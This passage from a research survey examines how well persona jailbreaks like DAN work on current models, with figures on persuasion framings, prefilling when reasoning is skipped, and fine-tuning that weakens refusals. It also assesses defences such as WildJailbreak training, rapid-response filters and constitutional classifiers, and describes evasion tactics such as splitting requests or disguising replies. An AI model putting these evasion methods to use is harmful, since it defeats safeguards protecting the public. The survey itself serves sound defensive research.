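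Whether a prompt works also depends on the subject of the request. Persuasion got Fable 5.1 to answer 45.6% of the requests about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable on technical subjects such as ransomware and exploits for security flaws, where both Fable models answered almost no requests. So the same framing could fail on Fable 5.1 with one request and on Opus 4.8 with another.

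Comparable results for other companies' models are harder to find, and many come from the companies themselves. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques and says it extends to longer interactions. These tests cover cyber misuse and don't isolate persona prompts, so Astra's refusal rate for DAN could be quite different.

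Developers don't always describe their newer models as more robust. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's responses to requests covered by the company's usage policy as similar to those of earlier models.

System cards also measure different things. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, Anthropic reports success over campaigns of 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures can't be compared with single-attempt rates, because a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about an 87% chance of at least one success over 200 independent attempts.

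Independent tests that run the same attack on several companies' models avoid this problem. *Automating Deception* (2025) ran such a test using jailbreaks that build up over several turns. With the earlier conversation included, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the requests for illegal help and to none of the offensive ones. Claude 3 Haiku averaged 1.35%. Including the conversation raised the average attack success rate against GPT-4o by 12.1 percentage points but slightly lowered it against Gemini. These jailbreaks weren't persona prompts, though many persona prompts also rely on later turns to keep the model in character.

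Open-weight models still vary a great deal. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models and found that the most effective one depended on the model and the type of request. Lu and colleagues' persona prompts got harmful answers from three open models in 65% to 89% of cases. These rates are far higher than any in Franco's tests, but Lu's personas were in the system message, where Evil Confidant also did much better in 2023. There is probably a real gap between hosted and open models, but comparing Lu's results with Franco's can't measure it.

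### Reasoning before answering

Some of the difference between current models may come from reasoning. Struppek and colleagues found that prefilling rarely worked on GPT-OSS-120B when the model reasoned before its reply, but nearly always worked when a user skipped that stage.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a different kind of jailbreak and similarly concludes that forcing the model to reason is the easiest way to prevent it. According to the paper, Claude Fable 5 is the first Anthropic model that returns an error when a user tries to switch reasoning off. If users can switch it off, the same model could resist a prompt with reasoning on and answer it with reasoning off.

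Reasoning might explain why Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in Franco's tests, but the two models presumably differ in many other ways. It doesn't explain Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion, assuming Fable 5.1 reasons as Fable 5 does. A persuasive framing gives the model reasons to answer, and a model that thinks about those reasons may accept them.

Neither the prefilling study nor the cipher study tested persona prompts with reasoning on and off. A reasoning model would probably recognise an old template like DAN easily, since it is widely discussed online, but that is a guess.

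### Filters outside the model

A hosted product can also use filters to block a prompt or reply that the model itself would have let through. In 2023 such filters made little difference. Shen and colleagues added three of them to GPT-3.5, one at a time. The average success rate, 68.5% without them, fell by 9.1 percentage points with OpenAI's moderation tool, 3.0 with a moderation model from OpenChatKit, and 1.9 with Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails.

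OpenAI's tool did much better against the most effective template, cutting its success rate from 99.4% to about 56%. It blocked none of the answers to health questions asked without the template, but it cut the template's success rate on health questions by 83 percentage points. The tool checks for content such as violence, hate and harassment, which ordinary health advice doesn't contain. It was probably flagging the offensive language that many personas use, so a politer persona might have got the same advice past it.

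Filters have improved since then. OpenAI says it now combines trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection of misuse after the event. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations for signs of cyber abuse, and for Astra it put more of the new work into the model's own refusals. It is also more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk, so two people could send the same prompt to the same model and get different results.

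Even good filters can fail against an attack designed for them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest current attack on deployed classifiers, evades them almost perfectly and leaves the model with almost all of its ability. A copied persona prompt was not designed to evade these classifiers, which is one reason to expect old templates to fail on a filtered product even when newer attacks succeed.

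A tester who sees only the returned text often can't tell whether a filter blocked a prompt or the model refused it. In Franco's refining attack, 91% of attempts on Opus 4.8 got a response, compared with only 56% on Fable 5. Among the attempts that got a response, the success rates were almost equal, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Fable 5 therefore did better against this attack mostly because fewer attempts got a reply. Either a filter or the model itself could have caused the missing replies.

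For one-shot persuasion, by contrast, the success rates among attempts that drew a response were 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. The models must therefore differ in something besides how often they respond, most likely their training.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Many organisations train open-weight models further for their own work. This can weaken a model's refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful, so two products built on the same model may respond differently to the same persona prompt.

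Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, asked whether the training method matters. They used six methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, engineering, legal or cybersecurity questions. They then tested it on the StrongREJECT questions with five simple jailbreaks, including DAN, a short role-play prompt and a request for an agreeable opening. The table shows the average success rate after training on mathematics.

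| Method | What it does | Average success |
|---|---|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates the example answers | 8.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Prefers one answer over another | 9.1% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Puts a "safe" or "unsafe" tag before each example | 9.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a request for bad behaviour to some training prompts | 10.1% |
| ORPO | Imitates good answers and contrasts them with bad ones | 6.8% |
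| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Penalises moving far from the original model | 11.5% |

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, did best. In this study, it minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ a weight. The first term is ordinary imitation. The second pushes the two answers apart.

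The paper's text describes supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation as consistently more vulnerable than the other methods, but these averages don't show that. Supervised fine-tuning has the second-lowest rate in the table. For the other three subjects, the averages lie between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points, so the differences between methods aren't reliable.

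The evidence for this claim is how jailbreak success rates changed during training. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, all the methods gave similar results. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded more often on the models trained with supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation, while the rates for ORPO and inoculation prompting rose much more slowly. Averaging the rates over all training lengths hides most of this change.

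Improving safety reduced ability. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model had a jailbreak success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, the jailbreak success rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems, which makes it a much better choice for mathematics.

The data wasn't quite the same for every method, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it that way. ORPO and direct preference optimisation also learned from rejected answers, some of them unsafe, which gave them some direct information about safety. That may explain part of ORPO's advantage, but direct preference optimisation had the same information and did no better than plain imitation.

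The researchers repeated the mathematics training on four other open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. After 25,000 tokens, results depended mainly on the starting model. After 400,000, they had begun to depend more on the training method. Tests of an original model may therefore be a poor guide to whether a persona prompt will work on a heavily customised version.

The models also answered personality questions about manipulation, narcissism and psychopathy. Long training with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation or inoculation prompting moved the answers towards these traits, although inoculation prompting limited the growth in jailbreaks. ORPO and KL-regularised fine-tuning hardly moved the answers, but KL-regularised fine-tuning had the highest average jailbreak rate in the table.

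This result fits poorly with a simple version of the role-play account. If persona prompts worked mainly because the model's usual character had weakened, models with a more stable character should have been more resistant. But a personality questionnaire is a crude measure of the Assistant's character, and only two of the five jailbreaks assign the model a role. The models also had at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only small added sets of weights, so fully retraining a large model could have a different effect.

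## Does training on collected prompts protect against new ones?

Training on collected prompts usually protects a model against those prompts and close copies of them. Its effect on new kinds of jailbreak varies much more. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, yet the model still answered many harmful requests disguised with other jailbreaks. The results seem to depend on how varied the training examples are and whether they include harmless requests.

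### From a collected jailbreak to training data

A collected jailbreak doesn't come with a safe reply for the model to learn, so a developer has to build training examples around it. The main steps are:

1. Separate the template from the request inside it.
2. Put many harmful requests into the template and pair each with a refusal or another safe reply.
3. Put harmless requests into the same template and pair each with a normal answer.
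4. Add direct harmful requests with refusals, along with ordinary instruction data.
5. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.
6. Test it on new requests, using families of jailbreak that the training data left out.

The third step is easy to overlook. If the training data contains only harmless requests without a jailbreak and harmful requests with one, a model could get every example right by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, without learning to recognise harm. That rule fails on harmless requests inside jailbreaks and on harmful requests without one, so adding both kinds to the data encourages the model to base its refusals on the request itself.

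The last step matters because collections contain so many near-duplicates. Imagine 100 prompts in 20 families of five close copies, with 80 prompts picked at random for training and 20 for testing. A test prompt has no relative in the training set only if its four copies all landed in the test set too, which has a probability of

$$\binom{19}{4} \Big/ \binom{99}{4} \approx 0.001$$

A filter that blocked only close copies of its training prompts would therefore block about 99.9% of the test prompts on average. If the developer instead kept four whole families for testing, such a filter would block none of the prompts in them.

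The developer also has to decide what counts as a family. Grouping prompts by how they work is safer than grouping them by wording, but it takes more judgement.

### Mining tactics from real conversations

Developers of leading models keep their safety data private, so much of the detailed public evidence comes from academic work. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a large open dataset built from jailbreak methods people used in real conversations with chatbots.

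The researchers searched two public archives, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They then ran the prompts on a lightly safety-trained model and kept about 16,850 that drew harmful replies.

After reading about 200 of these prompts, the researchers listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then wrote out the plain request behind each prompt in the full set, marked the tactics and defined any new ones. The tactics include adding a fictional disclaimer and threatening the model with termination. GPT-4 recorded 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by the meaning of their definitions.

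The same process produced 510 clusters from 666 prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection. The paper concludes that ordinary conversations contain a richer set of tactics, but this comparison is weak because the conversation set is 25 times larger and would be expected to contain more. The collected prompts used slightly more tactics each, averaging 6.6 compared with 6.3 for the conversations. The number of clusters also depends on how GPT-4 worded its definitions and how similar two definitions had to be to count as one.

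To produce training examples, the researchers gave a language model a harmful request and two to seven tactics from the 500 most common clusters, and told it to use the tactics to rewrite the request. They used classifiers to remove rewrites that went off topic or lost their harmful meaning. They also rewrote harmless requests with the same tactics. The result was WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 examples.

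| Kind of request | Number | Reply the model learns |
|---|---:|---|
| Direct and harmful | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Direct and harmless, but resembling a harmful one | 50,050 | Answer |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Harmless, inside a jailbreak | 78,706 | Answer |

GPT-4 wrote the direct requests and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. Each harmful jailbreak has the same refusal as the direct request it was rewritten from, so the model learns to refuse both in the same way.

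### What each kind of example contributes

The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 ordinary instructions and 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 from each of the dataset's four kinds. They first removed refusals from the ordinary data because some of those replies refused at first and then complied.

They also trained versions of the model with parts of WildJailbreak left out. The first three columns of figures in the table show how often each model gave a harmful answer, and the last shows how often it refused a harmless request written like a jailbreak.

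| Safety data | Direct requests | DAN-style templates | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Both direct kinds | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Both jailbreak kinds | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

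Training on direct requests did little to stop jailbreaks. The model refused almost all direct harmful requests but still answered 57.5% of the WildJailbreak attacks, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

The model trained only on harmful jailbreaks refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It also answered about a third of the direct harmful requests, compared with 59.1% without safety data. The drop shows that it had learned something about harm, but it still relied heavily on the form of the prompt, since a rule against jailbreak-like text would cause both mistakes.

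Adding harmless examples almost eliminated the unnecessary refusals. Surprisingly, it also cut the success rate of the DAN-style templates from 36.7% to 14.0%. The test used 300 prompts, so the sampling error of about 5 points either way is too small to explain the drop. One plausible explanation is that the model could no longer refuse prompts just because they looked like the training jailbreaks. It had to rely more on the request itself, which also helped with unfamiliar templates.

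The 1.7% success rate of WildJailbreak attacks shows that the model could handle new requests and new combinations of familiar tactics, but it is weak evidence of protection against unfamiliar tactics. Although the test requests were new, the tactics came from the same 500 clusters as those in the training data, and the researchers used the same method to produce both sets of attacks.

The result is still useful because a developer can't train on every combination. There are more than 20 million ways to choose three tactics from 500 clusters, and WildJailbreak has only 82,728 harmful jailbreaks, so the model must have learned something that carried over between combinations.

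The DAN-style templates are a better test of generalisation because Shen and colleagues collected them separately. They aren't completely new, though, since the people whose conversations the researchers mined had probably used persona prompts too.

In a smaller comparison, the researchers used only the DAN prompts collected by Shen and colleagues as safety training data. The attack success rate on the DAN-style test fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but on the WildJailbreak attacks it fell only from 71.0% to 68.3%, and direct harmful requests still succeeded 53.5% of the time. Some templates may have appeared in both the DAN training data and the DAN test, so the 27.3% figure may overstate the protection against new prompts.

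Training on one collection of persona prompts therefore protected the model mainly against similar prompts, while training on varied rewrites also protected it against DAN. The amount of data could explain part of the difference. But in other runs, training on just 2,000 WildJailbreak examples cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's own attacks from 72.5% to 9.5% and that of the DAN templates from 74.7% to 33.7%, so variety probably matters a lot.

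After training on the small dataset, the model refused 8.8% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. With 60,000 examples, it refused 3.2% of them and answered 2.3% of the WildJailbreak attacks. More data improved both results, so making a model safer doesn't always make it refuse more harmless requests.

The full WildJailbreak training had little effect on general usefulness. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 8.4% to 8.8%. However, the researchers modelled their harmless training requests on XSTest's categories, so XSTest wasn't a fully independent test.

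This kind of training requires no extra computation when the model runs, but the model has to be retrained. The main limitation is that Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, while the current models that resist old DAN templates have had much more safety training, most of it undisclosed.

### Learning from one observed attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that attackers will eventually break any fixed defence. They ask how quickly a company could block a new jailbreak after seeing a few successful examples.

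Their method uses a language model to summarise how an observed jailbreak works and then write similar prompts for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. It trains the defence on these prompts and on harmless ones from WildChat.

The researchers tested six attack strategies on GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with a separate filter that checked the user's prompt. They compared five defences: fine-tuning the filter, blocking prompts that matched written text patterns, training a simple classifier on the prompts' meaning, showing the filter similar jailbreaks, and adding a safety reminder to the prompt.

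Fine-tuning the filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and 93.6% on altered versions. The altered versions therefore kept 6.4% of their original success rate on average, about 16 times the 0.4% that the other prompts kept.

Text patterns did nearly as well as the fine-tuned filter on the familiar attacks, cutting their success more than 15-fold after one example, but lost much more of their effect on altered versions. This is expected because text patterns only block known wording, while the filter had evidently learned something broader.

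Much of this improvement came from the imitations. When the filter was trained only on the observed examples, the average success rate across familiar and altered attacks was 12%. With the full set of imitations, it was about 1.3%. Some imitations were poor copies of the original attack, so better ones might reduce the rate further.

The altered attacks were variations on strategies the filter had already been trained on. One added a request for an agreeable opening, another used a different encoding, and another put more examples in the prompt. Peng and colleagues didn't exclude a whole strategy from training, so their results show how well the filter handles new versions of known jailbreaks, but not how well it handles a new kind.

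The fine-tuned filter caused very few extra refusals on WildChat, but WildChat also supplied the harmless training examples, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped. WildChat mostly contains ordinary requests, and the training data had no matching set of harmless requests written as jailbreak prompts. The filter might therefore block a novelist's harmless role play, and the results would not show it.

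Running a filter on every prompt takes some extra computation, and the filter can be vulnerable too. The one in this study was itself a language model, and the researchers found that instructions in a prompt could influence its verdict.

A quick response also depends on the company noticing the attack and acting on it, which didn't always happen with the prompts Shen and colleagues collected. The approach works better against harms that require a long series of answers than against those where a single answer could be disastrous.

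### Training a separate filter from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate filters for particularly dangerous subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On chemical weapons, for example, the list permitted high-school chemistry but forbade advice on obtaining restricted chemicals.

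A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers then varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or putting them into known jailbreaks. Another automated process generated more attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The researchers thus used collected jailbreaks to disguise the training examples and the written rules to determine which examples counted as harmful.

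One filter read the prompt and another read the reply. The reply filter updated its estimate with every token so that it could stop an answer partway through. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability, after $t$ tokens, that the complete reply will be harmful, the system stops when

$$\max_{s \le t} p_s > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold catches more harmful replies but interrupts more harmless ones.

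The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make an early version answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Some tried DAN-style templates. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

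However, that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it unusable and should also have made it hard to jailbreak.

The improved version provides better evidence. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the filters reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5%. The held-out attacks used methods and text changes absent from training, including some entirely new jailbreaks. This is closer to a test on new families than anything in *Rapid Response*. However, the researchers chose the thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, so the held-out attacks may not have been completely separate.

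Sharma and colleagues report that the filters refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Over-refusal was more noticeable on chemistry questions, which are rare in general traffic. With a broader set of rules that also covered the other weapons, the over-refusal rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

The filters also reduced harmful answers far more than safety training did on a sample of the participants' prompts. A model with neither defence gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a safety-trained model to 14%, and the safety-trained model with both filters to 0.5%. These results don't show that safety training is generally weak, because the participants had written the prompts to get past the filters and had often changed the meaning of the question.

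### The newer filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could break up a harmful request within a prompt so that no part looked dangerous, or have the model disguise its reply so that the reply filter couldn't understand it without the prompt.

Attacks of this kind also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. By the usual definition, the jailbreak taxes were about 56% and 34%. The large difference suggests that a better attack might reduce capability even less.

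The researchers replaced the two filters with one that reads the prompt and reply together. They later reduced the computation needed by having a smaller filter check every conversation and send about 10% to a larger one. In the table, a serious weakness is a jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

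| System | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses | Cost relative to the older design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| One filter reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | About 28% |

The newer designs had roughly half as many weaknesses per attempt, but the counts are small. If the single filter were no better than the older pair, it would still have had about a one-in-four chance of having two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses. The systems also protected different Claude models.

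The saving from using two filters is easier to check. If the small filter costs $c$ per conversation and the larger one costs $3c$, the average is

$$c + 0.1 \times 3c = 1.3c$$

compared with $3c$ for using the larger filter every time. Newer models and other improvements account for the rest of the 5.4-fold saving.

The final version replaces the small filter with a linear probe. The probe calculates a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already produces, so it adds almost no computation. Suspicious conversations go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate filter.

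This system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial that didn't affect users, and it used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single filter that reads both. If the older design still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add about 1%, but this estimate is rough because the model has changed.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's, but one may still exist. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found such jailbreaks for the earlier two-filter version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Boundary Point Jailbreaking can also get past deployed classifiers.

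Results for these filters can't be compared directly with the WildJailbreak figures, because WildJailbreak covers 13 broad categories of risk, while the filters cover a few subjects that Anthropic considers especially dangerous. A persona prompt that asks for insults or a phishing email could work without triggering the filters.

### Reasoning over written rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. These serve some of the same purposes as Anthropic's lists, but the model has to apply the rules itself.

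A model that identifies what the user is asking for and compares it with a rule could handle unfamiliar prompts better, because it doesn't need to recognise the template. It might also refuse fewer harmless requests if the rules explain what is allowed and the model applies them well.

The extra computation comes from writing the reasoning. In a hypothetical example, a model that writes 200 tokens of safety reasoning before a 400-token answer generates 50% more text. A model that already reasons about every request might need to add much less.

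It's hard to isolate how much the method improves safety. OpenAI combined it with reinforcement learning from human feedback and instruction ranking when training gpt-oss-20b, so tests of that model can't separate their effects. The prefilling results for GPT-OSS-120B don't show the method's effect either, because they compare the same model with and without reasoning and don't include a model trained without the rules.

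Shida and colleagues argue that such reasoning can fail when a prompt makes too many demands at once. They report that gpt-oss-20b mostly resisted certain techniques when they were used separately, but combining them raised the number of subjects on which it gave harmful answers from one to five out of seven.

That difference could be chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.10). It also doesn't show that the model ran out of capacity to reason about safety, because the researchers didn't measure its reasoning. The combined prompt may have presented the request more persuasively. The researchers suggest that training can't cover the enormous number of possible combinations, but the WildJailbreak results show that training doesn't always have to cover them all.

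### Retraining on newly found persona prompts

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for jailbreaks from the points of view of different users, such as a doctor, a student or a criminal. These personas describe the person asking rather than a character for the model to play, such as DAN, although role play was one of the tactics in the search.

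Giving the attacking model a wider range of personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts it found for each harmful goal, which makes the method useful for producing training data. Depending on the attacking model, between 66% and 96% of the prompts that succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B also got past Llama Guard 3, a separate filter.

The researchers then trained small added sets of weights on the new prompts. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that the defence caught, rose from 0.36 to 0.99. The F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, rose from 0.53 to 0.96. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that really were harmful, and we can recover it from the other two:

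$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R-F_1}$$

If the published figures describe the same model, precision fell from close to 1 before the training to about 0.93 afterwards. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the defence would then block about 7% of the harmless ones. The paper calls the false positives minimal, but a 7% rate would be far too high for a general chat product if it also applied to ordinary traffic.

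Morasso and colleagues attacked the retrained models again and found that they resisted. This is a fairer test than replaying the old prompts, because the attacking models could write new ones. But the personas and tactics came from the same search method, so the result, like WildJailbreak's 1.7%, doesn't show how the models would handle another family of jailbreaks.

### Known wording or the request itself

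These results support two interpretations. Models trained on collected jailbreaks may learn to recognise familiar wording and tactics, or to judge what the user is asking for, whatever text surrounds the request.

The evidence that models learn to refuse familiar wording is strongest when the training data is narrow. Training on DAN prompts had almost no effect on other attacks, and a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks refused more than half of the harmless requests written in the same style. GPT-3.5's refusals to do simple arithmetic inside old jailbreak templates fit the same pattern.

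Varied data produced broader protection, especially when it included harmless examples. The WildJailbreak model became more resistant to templates from a separate collection and still answered nearly all the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not just learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Instruction ranking and activation capping also reduced jailbreak success without teaching the model a list of templates, which shows that some protection doesn't depend on having seen the prompt before.

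Most models probably learn some of each. DAN-style templates still succeeded 14.0% of the time against a model trained on all four kinds of data, although it answered only 3.1% of direct harmful requests. Both tests used requests from the same benchmark, so the wording around a request still seems to have affected whether the model answered.

Anthropic's original reply filter checked only the content of the model's reply, so it couldn't have recognised DAN or any other prompt template. This protected it from changes in the prompt's wording but left it vulnerable to disguised replies, which is why the newer filters check both the prompt and the reply.
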